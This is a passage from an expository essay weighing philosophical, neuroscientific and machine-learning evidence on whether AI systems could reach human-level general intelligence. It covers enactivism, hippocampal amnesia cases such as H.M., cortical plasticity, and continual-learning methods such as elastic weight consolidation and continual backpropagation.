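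According to Orange Pill Wiki's *Thompson's Nature Letter (2025)*, a letter in Nature, "Why AI will never be able to acquire human-level intelligence", took both steps. The wiki dates the letter to January 2025 and lists its signatories as Federico Benitez, Cecilia Heyes, Gualtiero Piccinini and Thompson. They reportedly named three capacities that large language models appear to lack. The first is generalization, which supposedly requires a body that has experienced the world through several senses. The second is representation, meaning a model of the world good enough to anticipate the consequences of an action. The third is selection, meaning picking out relevant information using a sense of what matters that comes from an organism's needs and history.

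The wiki is a secondary source, so its summary of the letter calls for some caution. It describes the letter as straightforward enactivism, but Piccinini is best known for defending the view that minds compute. If the summary is right, only selection is directly connected to staying alive. A machine with cameras and microphones also senses the world in several ways, and engineers can test whether it anticipates consequences. "Appear to lack" is also a much weaker claim than "never". According to the wiki, critics called the letter unfalsifiable or question-begging, and the second charge seems fair for selection. If relevance means relevance to an organism's needs, a machine without needs lacks this ability by definition, however well it picks out the important line in a medical record.

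### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, go further and try to identify something that organisms can do and algorithms cannot. They borrow a list of what general intelligence involves, which includes reasoning and learning but also setting one's own goals and coping with ill-defined situations. Like the enactivists, they trace goals to self-maintenance. They place "the transition from matter to mattering" in organisms that can regulate their own boundaries as well as maintain themselves, and so can respond to their surroundings according to what is good or bad for them.

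They then turn to affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson for what the surroundings offer an agent, for good or ill. A step lets people climb, for example, and a locked door keeps them out. They claim that nobody could list all the affordances of even a simple object. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it also opens paint cans, wedges doors and scrapes putty off windows. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack with bottles in the cylinder bores, or a surface for cracking coconuts. These uses do not follow from one another. Someone using the block as a paperweight needs only its weight and can ignore the corners that would crack a coconut.

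Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can only combine and draw inferences from the categories it started with. They compare it to a child with Lego bricks, who can build an enormous number of things, but only those the studs allow. With sticky tape and a knife, the child could join the bricks in any way and cut them to any shape, and nobody could list the possibilities in advance. People and crows are like the child with the tape and knife. Roli and colleagues conclude that AGI is impossible in any system equivalent to a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

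They think a robot body would not help. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only the engine block. Moving at random, it may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it has no way of telling that "hard and sharp" is useful while "moves to the left" is not. It also cannot tell whether it is getting closer to a solution, because the solution takes several steps and none of them brings a measurable improvement by itself. They explicitly exempt machines built from living cells, from which they would expect more.

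A serious weakness of this argument is that an algorithm can find things without a complete list of them. Nobody can finish listing the prime numbers, but a short program will eventually reach any of them. Every use of an object depends on physical properties such as weight, hardness and shape, so a program that models those properties can check an object against a problem without consulting a list of uses. This is a reply to an objection Roli and colleagues could make, that primes share a definition and the uses of an engine block do not. They even describe how a program could work out the coconut trick if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable.

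They answer that this would not be a real discovery, because the solution was already implicit in what the program started with. But a crow also starts with senses and expectations from evolution and experience. If prior knowledge of hard corners disqualifies the program, it should also disqualify the crow. The robot in their example searches blindly only because they gave it no such knowledge.

They anticipate several other objections, including that deep learning finds patterns nobody specified. They reply that the designers still choose the variables and the measure of success, so the network never decides what is worth finding. They also consider the objection that programs surprise their makers, and reply, correctly, that a chess program's moves can be unforeseeable and still follow entirely from its rules. But that means the unforeseeable behaviour of organisms does not show that they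 do something no algorithm could.

They call it a "quite serious" objection that nobody may be able to tell a good algorithmic imitation of agency from real agency, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They respond that their account explains more than the alternative, since it covers self-repair as well as goal-seeking. That may be a good reason to prefer it as a theory of organisms, but it is no reason to expect a machine to fail at any particular task.

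Roli and colleagues do offer some evidence from artificial life, a field in which researchers try to evolve digital creatures inside a computer. In Avida, one of the best-known programs, the creatures process nutrients, reproduce, and sometimes become parasites on one another. Roli and colleagues say that such simulations always stop producing anything fundamentally new, and that Avida's creatures can exploit a "new" food only because the programmers had already made it a possible food. The plateau needs explaining, but theirs is not the only possible explanation, since a small, simple world might stop producing new things whether or not its inhabitants are algorithms.

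A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objected to a different passage, in which Roli and colleagues say that an AI system's actions do not come from "the historicity of internal organization". The commenter argued that a language model's weights are gigabytes of such history, built up in training, and that the context window adds a short-term version. This is right about the literal wording, since a trained model's answers depend on its past as well as on the current question. But it misses the underlying idea that an organism's history includes building the organism. Training changes a model's weights but does not build or repair the chips that hold them.

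### Storms, sums and consciousness

Many philosophers think that this difference has no bearing on intelligence. Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is its role (how it responds to inputs, affects other states and leads to behaviour), regardless of what it is made of. Similarly, an artificial heart is a heart because it pumps blood, even though it was manufactured. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* (2022) states that, as a consequence, unless we think mind and body are separate things, there is no fundamental reason why a large and accurate enough simulation of a human nervous system could not be as intelligent as a human being.

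A common reply is that a simulation is not the real thing. A computer that simulates a storm stays dry, but one that simulates an accountant adding up a column of figures gets the actual total. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether simulating intelligence produces real intelligence, as simulating addition produces a real sum. Most of the definitions in the previous section concern solving problems, acquiring skills and achieving goals. If a simulated engineer designs a bridge that stands up, the design is as good as a real engineer's, which suggests that a simulation of intelligence in this sense would be intelligent. Roli and colleagues can resist this conclusion only by denying that anyone could write an accurate enough simulation, so their case relies heavily on their claim about algorithms.

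The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, questions the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on the present path and would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, reports that Seth's essay on the subject won a Berggruen prize. Seth's argument is about consciousness, though readers sometimes take claims of this kind to be about intelligence. A machine that feels nothing might still prove theorems, so someone could accept everything Seth argues and also agree with Chen and colleagues that language models already have human-level intelligence.

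The same goes for some claims about agency. Hossaini (2025), in *Special Issue, "What AI Can Learn from Biology"*, associates intelligence with information and rationality, and agency with embodiment, judgement and how a thing's matter is organized. By that division, Noble's argument and much of Jaeger's are about agency. According to Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues reject the lack of agency or a sense of self as a reason to deny that language models are intelligent. Roli and colleagues count setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so their argument is still about intelligence, but anyone who defines general intelligence without it need not accept their conclusion.

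### Where goals come from

Even on their definition, a trained system's goals may be its own. Developers give a model its goals by choosing what training rewards, but natural selection likewise gave people hunger, and no one chose to need water. If a person's goal can be her own even though she did not choose it, then coming from training does not by itself disqualify a model's goals.

Enactivists can point out that an animal that ignores its hunger dies, whereas a released model that gives a wrong answer carries on unchanged. But it is hard to see why this difference should make the animal's judgement better. A surgeon who decides whether to operate on a stranger is not risking her own life, and her judgement may be better for it. People can also pursue goals that may kill them, as hunger strikers do. Enactivists usually say that such goals grew out of bodily needs, through habits and social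 ties. That may explain how people became intelligent, but a machine might become intelligent in a different way.

Some machines also already do difficult things without maintaining themselves. A chess program beat the human world champion in 1997, and GPT-4 did very well in the American bar exam. An enactivist might reply that GPT-4 learned from text written by living people. This is true, but it is again a point about how a system becomes intelligent. Language models, like libraries, could not have existed without living things, but it does not follow that a model must be alive to use what it has learned.

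### Having a body

Some writers hold that intelligence requires a body but not self-maintenance. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that a system cannot plan a feasible route unless it understands what "feasible" involves, such as headroom and how much weight a floor can bear. They also argue that language leaves things out. For example, every explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately rests on people having eaten bananas of that colour without coming to harm.

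There is no agreed test for AGI, so they also think most discerning researchers would remain unconvinced until an AI system had successfully run a robot in the real world, in uncontrolled conditions, for a long time. They mention young children, who get by in the world without anyone having to reboot, retrain or redesign them. This may well be right about what would convince people, but it does not show that a body is necessary, because a mind could be intelligent before it had convinced anyone.

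They also ask for only a modest form of embodiment. Their definition covers engagement with a "physical or virtual environment" through sensing and movement, so a character in a good enough simulation could qualify. Their real-world robot would still qualify if technicians changed its batteries every night.

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, also include a body, but as an ingredient of the greatest human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. The other ingredients are language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness. Of these, they think chatbots currently lack a body and, apparently, awareness. They also note that we do not call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home over more than 100 kilometres, because evolution equips nearly all pigeons to do it. By the same reasoning, we would not call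 a person intelligent for healing a cut on her finger.

The computer scientist Peter Denning thinks the obstacle is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people cannot fully put into words. SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence* reports his example of a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how she plays so well. He also cites Cyc, a project that spent 40 years recording common sense as written facts and reached 25 million entries, but still could not make software expert. Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write down everything they know, but a machine can learn some skills without anyone writing them down. Roli and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that can learn a fast, steady gait from the forces it senses through its feet. Denning adds that a robot could not grasp how a musician feels, but this objection is again about consciousness.

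### A view on which machines can have both

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote with Richards about AI's dependence on people, agrees that life and intelligence belong together, and he thinks machines can have both. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he treats both as kinds of computation. He draws on John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine and on an experiment he ran with colleagues. They filled a computer's memory with short strings of random bytes. A program then repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as code that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves. Although the program didn't reward any behavior, strings that copied themselves appeared and took over after millions of these encounters.

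Agüera y Arcas thinks this is how purpose enters the world, because a piece of such a string has a function if the string would not last without it. He argues that intelligence is largely prediction, which helps living things persist, and that large language models have a genuine form of intelligence. He also considers symbiosis important. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, were once free-living bacteria, and now mitochondria and our cells depend on each other. He sees people and their machines as the same sort of partnership. If he is right, a machine's dependence on people is not evidence against its intelligence.

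The experiment counts against the claim that nothing with a function can arise in a computer unless a programmer puts it there. Roli and colleagues could answer that the code included instructions for copying bytes, so replication was implicit from the start. They could add that the strings do not make the computer they run on, so they are not autopoietic in the way a cell is. The second answer is better. They would be conceding that a program can come to have parts with functions, and self-production would be the remaining difference.

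### From a cell to a power station

The fact that living things maintain themselves supports the claim that a self-maintaining system can have needs without a designer to assign them. Concluding that intelligence requires self-maintenance takes two further premises. The first is that nothing else could give a system goals of its own, which would exclude machines from having such goals. The second is that having such goals is part of the definition of intelligence, which would then exclude machines from being intelligent. Neither premise is absurd, but the biology doesn't imply them.

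Even if both are true, an intelligent machine would not have to run mines and chip factories, because an autopoietic system can depend heavily on others. A tapeworm builds its own tissues from food that its host found, ate and digested. Similarly, a machine could repair its own body with parts that people delivered, in a building that they kept powered. It would have something at stake, yet it would stop working if those people stopped supporting it. The claim that general intelligence requires control of the whole supply chain therefore needs a separate argument.

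AI could still be dangerous even if these theories are right. Roli and colleagues warn that an AGI able to choose its own goals would not share our interests and might be beyond human control. Noble wants governments to regulate research that might produce artificial agency by accident. Denning thinks machines may create serious dangers even if they never think like humans. And a robot economy that rebuilt its own factories could do without people even if every program in it only mimicked an agent, as Jaeger would say.

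## Studies of brains and of people with memory loss

People who doubt that machines can learn as humans do usually have the human brain in mind, which keeps learning for decades without stopping for retraining. Studies of the brain are relevant to the learning claim because they describe what this ability consists of. They are also relevant to the definitional claim, because some people who have lost most of their ability to form new memories still do well on intelligence tests.

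It is well established that people can remember an event after experiencing it once, and that they usually add new knowledge without losing the old, though researchers still argue about how the brain manages this. People also learn faster in fields they already know. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts, learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. The blogger thinks current language models are weakest at this kind of cumulative learning. The popular idea that the brain is a general-purpose learner, in which almost any region can take over almost any job, is much less certain.

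### How a connection between neurons changes

Neurons pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. The strength of a synapse determines how much one neuron's activity affects the next, so it is roughly like a weight in an artificial neural network. The brain's capacity to change with experience, called plasticity, comes largely from synapses strengthening and weakening.

Researchers understand one kind of synaptic strengthening, long-term potentiation, especially well. When a neuron fires, it releases a chemical that reaches NMDA receptors on the receiving neuron. These receptors respond only if the receiving neuron is already electrically active, which normally requires input from many fibres at almost the same moment. The synapse therefore strengthens when both neurons are active together, and the change can last for days or weeks.

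McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe experiments that connect this process to learning. Drugs that block NMDA receptors stop animals from learning new locations, but the animals can still use what they learned before. Electrical stimulation that strengthens the synapses to their limit also impairs spatial learning, presumably because it leaves no room for further change. Most of this evidence comes from the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe. For the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, McClelland and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet determined exactly which signals control the changes. In an artificial network, these signals are known because the training program calculates every change.

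### Fast storage and slow learning

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain has two learning systems because one system could not do the work of both well. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland illustrate this theory, called complementary learning systems, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* with the example of someone who meets a lion at a watering hole and needs to remember it after that one encounter.

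The encounter produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex. The hippocampus receives a compressed version, in which a small set of neurons represents this combination of place and animal, and the synapses among those neurons strengthen quickly. If the person later sees the watering hole, that part of the pattern reactivates the rest, and connections from the hippocampus back to the neocortex bring the lion to mind. The hippocampus also replays the pattern during sleep and rest. Each replay changes the neocortex slightly, and after enough of them the neocortex can retrieve the memory without the hippocampus.

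Work on artificial networks explains why the brain doesn't take the simpler route of storing the lion in the neocortex straight away. The psychologist David Rumelhart trained a small network on facts about living things, so that "robin can" produced "grow", "move" and "fly". He presented each fact many times, mixed in with the others, and each presentation changed the weights only a little. Changes that suited many facts added up, while changes that suited only one tended to cancel out. The network thus came to represent similar things in similar ways, which helps it generalize to a new bird. Large changes made for the lion alone could damage what such a network had learned about other animals, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

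The theory predicts that damage to the hippocampus should harm recent memories more than old ones, and experimenters have found this in several species. In two studies, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested on it, while rats that lost it later did much better. Simple fading cannot explain this result, because it would never make an older memory stronger than a newer one. In people with severe damage, the weakened memories can reach back 15 years or more.

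There is also direct evidence of replay from recordings of 50 to 100 neurons in a rat's hippocampus. Cells that fired together while the rat explored also tended to fire together when it slept afterwards, but not when it had slept beforehand. These recordings cannot establish that replay has any effect. Kumaran and colleagues cite a better test, in which researchers blocked the output of one part of the hippocampus in mice after training. This reduced the bursts of activity associated with replay and impaired the transfer of the memory to longer-term storage.

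Later work has revised parts of the theory. Kumaran and colleagues accept that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge, which would help explain why experts learn fast in their own field. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* also mentions rival theories in which some memories depend on the hippocampus for life.

Kumaran and colleagues say that intelligent agents must possess two learning systems. If they are right, a language model that wrote every conversation straight into its weights would be badly designed. A better design is possible, and engineers have already borrowed replay from the brain. A model that keeps notes even has a kind of fast store, but it normally has no way to transfer the notes into its weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that synapses change over anything from milliseconds to a lifetime,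 whereas a language model has a sharp boundary between its context window and its weights. The blogger suggests that developers may have to remove this boundary, but thinks that combining existing methods might also be enough.

### Rewired ferrets and blind readers

If the whole cortex used one general learning procedure, a region's function would depend on the signals it received, and a hearing region that received signals from the eyes might learn to see. Researchers tried this in day-old ferrets by redirecting nerve fibres from the eye to the relay that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets had grown up, their auditory cortex contained patches of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as the visual cortex does.

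In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets could still detect lights after damage to the usual visual pathway, but not after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. That region must therefore have been processing some visual information.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept the result but think people read too much into it. They say a region has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it would not normally perform, and thereby affects behaviour. The ferrets only had to detect a light, which did not require the new cells that responded to angles. The experimenters themselves suggested that the main sensory areas all perform similar operations on the signals they receive. Nobody knows whether the same surgery would work with the prefrontal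 cortex, which is built differently.

This explanation weakens the idea of a general procedure but does not rule it out. If sensory areas treat all their inputs alike, they share a general mechanism for handling sensory signals. But that gives little support to the claim that the cortex can learn anything.

Scans of blind people show activity in the visual cortex when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. To test whether this activity matters, researchers used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which magnetic pulses briefly disrupt the brain tissue beneath them. Pulses at the back of the head doubled the number of errors blind people made in reading Braille, compared with pulses into the air.

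Makin and Krakauer doubt that the visual cortex had taken over the processing of touch. The pulses disrupted Braille reading more over the visual cortex than over the region that handles touch from the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex was only helping. In another study, pulses over the visual cortex impaired blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have come from disrupted language. The effects of such pulses also spread to other regions. Sighted people who learn Braille also activate a "visual" word area when they read with their fingers. Some children born with dense cataracts, who had surgery to remove them as late as age 12, could see something immediately. They also misjudged the length of lines in a standard optical illusion, as other people do. This would be surprising if their visual cortex had switched to other functions.

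Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, think Makin and Krakauer's criteria are reasonable, but doubt that existing abilities can explain everything. In people born blind, parts of the visual cortex respond more strongly to sentences with more complex grammar and are sensitive to the difficulty of mathematical problems. Those with more of this activity also do better on grammar tasks. Similar language tasks do not engage the visual cortex of sighted people. These findings are the best evidence in this debate that a cortical region can take on something quite new, but they are mostly correlations, so the activity could be a by-product of language processing elsewhere.

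Experiments on deaf cats suggest how far a brain region's role can change. In three cats deafened soon after birth, researchers used cooling to temporarily switch off an auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds. The deaf cats almost completely lost the ability to locate visual targets on the side opposite the cooled area, while hearing cats kept it. When the researchers cooled a visual area instead, both groups lost the ability, so the auditory area could contribute to the deaf cats' vision but could not replace the visual system.

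Age also limits what experience can change. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eye of newborn kittens for several months. When they reopened it, the kittens saw very badly with that eye, and most of the cells they tested in the visual cortex responded only to the other one. Closing an adult cat's eye had far less effect. Neuroscientists call a stage when experience has this much influence a critical period. Makin and Krakauer add that in a normal cat most of the cells already receive input from both eyes, so the open eye did not need to recruit new cells, and strengthening its existing connections would have been enough.

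Even a baby's brain does not easily give its regions new functions. Most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities. Some whose stroke is in the left hemisphere learn to speak normally using the matching regions on the right, but in most people those regions already play some part in language.

Brains therefore seem to learn within a plan that is largely in place at birth. This is another reason not to demand that a machine be able to learn everything. Human learning is still just as impressive, because a person can take up law or the violin without any part of the brain changing its basic function.

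### Intelligence without new memories

Henry Molaison, known in research papers as H.M., had epilepsy from the age of ten. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. His seizures became less severe, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events.

At an examination in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953. He had talked to a doctor just before he came into the room but denied that anyone had spoken to him. Yet his IQ was 112 (the average is 100), compared with 104 before the operation, as Scoville and Milner reported in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). It was 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*.

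Other patients show a similar contrast between intelligence and memory. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes four men with damage to the hippocampus on both sides, whose verbal IQs ranged from 99 to 116. The man who scored 116 had to abandon a PhD because of his poor memory. K.C., a patient described in *Memory as Social Glue*, lost nearly all of his hippocampus in a motorcycle accident but kept his overall intellectual ability. The three patients in *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* had below-average IQs of 84, 94 and 98, but their memory scores were much lower, at 57, 63 and 73.

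These cases are good evidence that someone can be intelligent without being able to form new lasting memories of events. The former PhD student might well fail Goertzel's college test, but it would be strange to say that he was no longer generally intelligent. His case is also a problem for the Hendrycks checklist, which requires long-term memory storage.

Normal IQ scores show that reasoning and old knowledge can survive amnesia, but not that amnesia leaves general intelligence unaffected. An IQ test consists of short problems and questions about words and facts, so people can do well without remembering anything from the day before. Their memory loss would become apparent much sooner in a job.

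H.M. also continued to learn some things. Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that he received spoken instructions every time, so his performance did not rest on practised movement alone. This is a good reason not to separate skill neatly from knowledge, but the instructions can't explain why he got better. In 1966 he drew the floor plan of the house where he was living, which greatly surprised Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for many years (MIT, *An unforgettable life*). McClelland and colleagues report that even people with very severe amnesia can slowly learn material they encounter repeatedly.

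H.M. therefore only roughly resembles a model with frozen weights. He could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, while a model can use everything in its context window. But practice still changed his brain, and it doesn't change frozen weights. None of these patients had lost every form of plasticity, so their cases cannot show whether a person could think normally without any.

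He had also learned normally for 27 years before the operation. Skotko (2004) describes his general knowledge from before 1953 as normal and his ability to acquire new facts as profoundly impaired. *The Nature of Amnesia* reports, however, that he could not recall personal episodes from before the surgery, which fits the rival theories that such memories always need the hippocampus. Because his ability to learn new facts was impaired only in adulthood, his case is useful evidence about whether someone can remain intelligent after such a loss, but provides very little evidence about how people become intelligent in the first place.

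People with developmental amnesia, a similar memory loss that begins at birth or in childhood, provide better evidence on that. In 1997, the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. One had been injured at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. All three had great difficulty remembering everyday events, but they went to mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

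These young people show that a child can become intelligent without normal memory for events. But they spent years learning to read and acquiring facts, so their cases don't show that a child could become intelligent without learning. They also still had part of the hippocampus, which may have helped.

### A child's words and a model's text

People become intelligent with far fewer words than language models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is over 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child encounters by that age.

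The figures overstate the gap in learning ability, partly because the model learns more from its text. A 13-year-old knows one or two languages and some school subjects, while the model learns many languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine.

The child also starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model's weights start out random. The human genome is far smaller than Llama 3's training data, since its roughly 3 billion letters would fit into 750 megabytes at two bits each. But genes don't have to store facts if they can build a brain that learns the right things easily. Makin and Krakauer report that the brain's map of the body is largely in place at birth, and that working visual circuits develop in fish even without the neural activity that normally accompanies development. A model trained from scratch therefore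 has to learn some of what a child inherits, in addition to what a child learns.

Children also see, touch and move things, and adults answer them. This must help, but it is hard to say how much. Children born blind learn to talk, so sight cannot explain the whole difference, though they can still hear, touch things and talk with people.

Nobody can measure evolution's contribution in words, so the ratio does not tell us how much better the brain's learning procedure is. The gap still matters in practice, because developers can make up for slow learning where people have already written a great deal, as they have about programming, but not when a pump in a particular mine starts to fail in a new way. A machine that had to keep the mine running would need to learn from a handful of breakdowns, as a good mechanic does.

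### Applying brain evidence to machines

Evidence from the brain is better at refuting claims about what intelligence requires than at establishing them. One person who reasons well but can't form new lasting memories of events is a counterexample to the claim that every intelligent system must be able to form them. But if damage to the hippocampus ruins someone's memory, that shows only that human memory depends on the hippocampus. A machine might store its experiences in a database, without anything like a hippocampus.

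Even conclusions about brains need care, because injuries rarely affect only one structure. Scoville and Milner compared nine patients and found that memory loss was generally worse in those who had lost more of the hippocampus. But H.M.'s surgeon also removed almost all of his amygdala, a neighbouring structure, and left about half of the main body of the hippocampus. *What's new with the amnesic patient H.M.?* (Corkin, 2002) adds that H.M.'s slow movements probably came from damage to another region, the cerebellum, caused by an epilepsy drug.

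Experimenters can control brain damage better in animals than in people, but not perfectly. *Quality Controls* describes an influential monkey study whose labels for the damaged areas were inaccurate. Animals may also respond differently from people. According to *Memory, modelling and Marr*, early attempts to reproduce H.M.'s amnesia in monkeys and rats largely failed.

Brain images can also exaggerate change. A map of the visual cortex may colour each point according to the eye that affects it more, so a cell that slightly prefers the left eye looks the same as one that ignores the right eye. If a slight preference later shifts to the other eye, the colour changes and the region seems to have changed function. Makin and Krakauer attribute much of the belief in reorganisation to maps like these.

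Machines have no brain regions, so findings about which region does what are of little use for understanding them. The argument for two learning systems is more applicable, because it concerns any network that stores many things in the same connections. Researchers can test it directly by training an artificial network on one task after another and measuring what it forgets.

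## Experiments on networks that keep training

Learning a new task can damage an old one even in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network estimates the price of a bag of fruit by multiplying the number of apples by one weight and the number of pears by the other, then adding the results. Both weights start at 0. In task A, every bag holds one apple and costs £1, so training raises the apple weight to 1 and leaves the pear weight at 0. In task B, every bag holds one apple and one pear and costs £3.

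The network's first estimate for task B is £1, which is £2 too low. The data doesn't show which fruit accounts for the shortfall, so each training step raises both weights equally, until they reach 2 and 1. The network now prices the mixed bag correctly but prices a single apple at £2. Weights of 1 and 2 would have been right for both tasks, but training missed them because both pairs of weights fit task B equally well. Large networks also use the same weights for many tasks, which is why they are prone to catastrophic forgetting.

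Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. It differs from forgetting, which makes a network worse at old tasks, and it can occur even when the network remembers those tasks well. The fruit network has forgotten the price of an apple, but it could relearn the price as easily as before. A machine that learned throughout its life as people do would have to avoid both problems.

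### Protecting what a network has learned

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, a long-standing method that mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for new ones. If some of the bags in task B held only an apple, they would keep pulling the apple weight back towards 1, and the pear weight would have to rise to 2. The main objection, made in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), is that replay is impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the stored examples would grow in proportion to that number.

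They proposed elastic weight consolidation, which stores no examples and instead makes important weights harder to change. While the network learns task B, it minimizes

loss on task B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The sum runs over all the weights. wᵢ is a weight's current value and wᵢ* is its value at the end of task A, so the penalty grows as the weight moves away from its old value. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare this to a spring. Fᵢ is the spring's stiffness, which measures how sharply the loss on task A rises when that weight moves. Engineers can estimate it from the slopes that training already calculates. They also choose λ, a single number that sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

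In the fruit example, if the loss is half the squared error, F is 1 for the apple weight and 0 for the pear weight, because the pear weight made no difference in task A. The penalty therefore holds the apple weight in place and leaves the pear weight free, and training ends at the correct values of 1 and 2. If both springs had a stiffness of 1 and λ were 2, training would end at 1.5 and 0.5, and the network would be wrong about both bags.

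Kirkpatrick and colleagues found much the same with real networks. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then created each new task by choosing a new way to shuffle the pixels and applying it to every image. Ordinary training soon ruined performance on the first task. Pulling every weight toward its old value with equal strength protected that task better but prevented the network from learning the second properly. Elastic weight consolidation let the network learn many tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

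They also trained a game-playing agent on ten Atari games in turn. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for play at human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, whereas the agent with elastic weight consolidation learned to play several games. That agent also replayed recent experience and had a few weights reserved for each game, so elastic weight consolidation may not explain all of the improvement. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), who repeated the digit experiments under the same title, also found much less forgetting, but slightly slower learning of new tasks. Some trade-off is hard to avoid, because a weight held in place for an old task is less free to change for a new one.

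More recent methods change only a small part of the network. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes a language model with memory layers, which contain many separate slots. Training changes only the slots most relevant to the new text, which are ranked by a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words. On factual questions, this gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than changing all the weights or using LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small add-ons.

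*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that developers have already trained. The models adapted quickly and forgot little. Training all the weights instead taught them little and badly damaged their performance on school maths problems. These results are encouraging but mostly concern facts, which a model can already look up in a document. Learning to nurse patients or repair pumps takes much more than storing facts, and it is not clear that a skill would fit into a few slots.

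### Networks that stop being able to learn

Preventing forgetting would not be enough if the network gradually became unable to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested whether this happens, using much longer sequences of tasks than most earlier studies. The researchers trained a network to distinguish two classes of photographs at a time from ImageNet, a labelled collection. One task might be to tell cats from houses, for example, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and was then tested on 200 new ones. The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones.

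The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. A linear network does about as well, so the extra layers had stopped being useful. Smaller training steps delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

A further experiment ruled out forgetting as the cause. Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to distinguish 100 classes of image, adding five classes at a time while continuing to train it on the old ones. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training improved accuracy at first but reduced it after 40 classes, and by 100 classes the network's accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

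They found a more severe failure in a simulated robot ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Every 2 million time steps they changed the friction of the floor, so the ant had to adapt its walk. With a standard algorithm, it walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. A reinforcement learner gets different data whenever its behaviour changes, even if its environment stays the same.

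As the networks lost plasticity, some units began to output zero for every example. Small changes to the weights leading into such a unit make no difference to its output, so training can't adjust them and the unit may stay dead. Up to a quarter of the units died in a long series of shuffled-digit tasks. The weights also grew, which tends to slow learning, and many units came to do nearly the same thing as others. Dohare and colleagues found that Adam, a widely used training method, made the loss of plasticity worse.

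Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small step to ordinary training. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output of the unit| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

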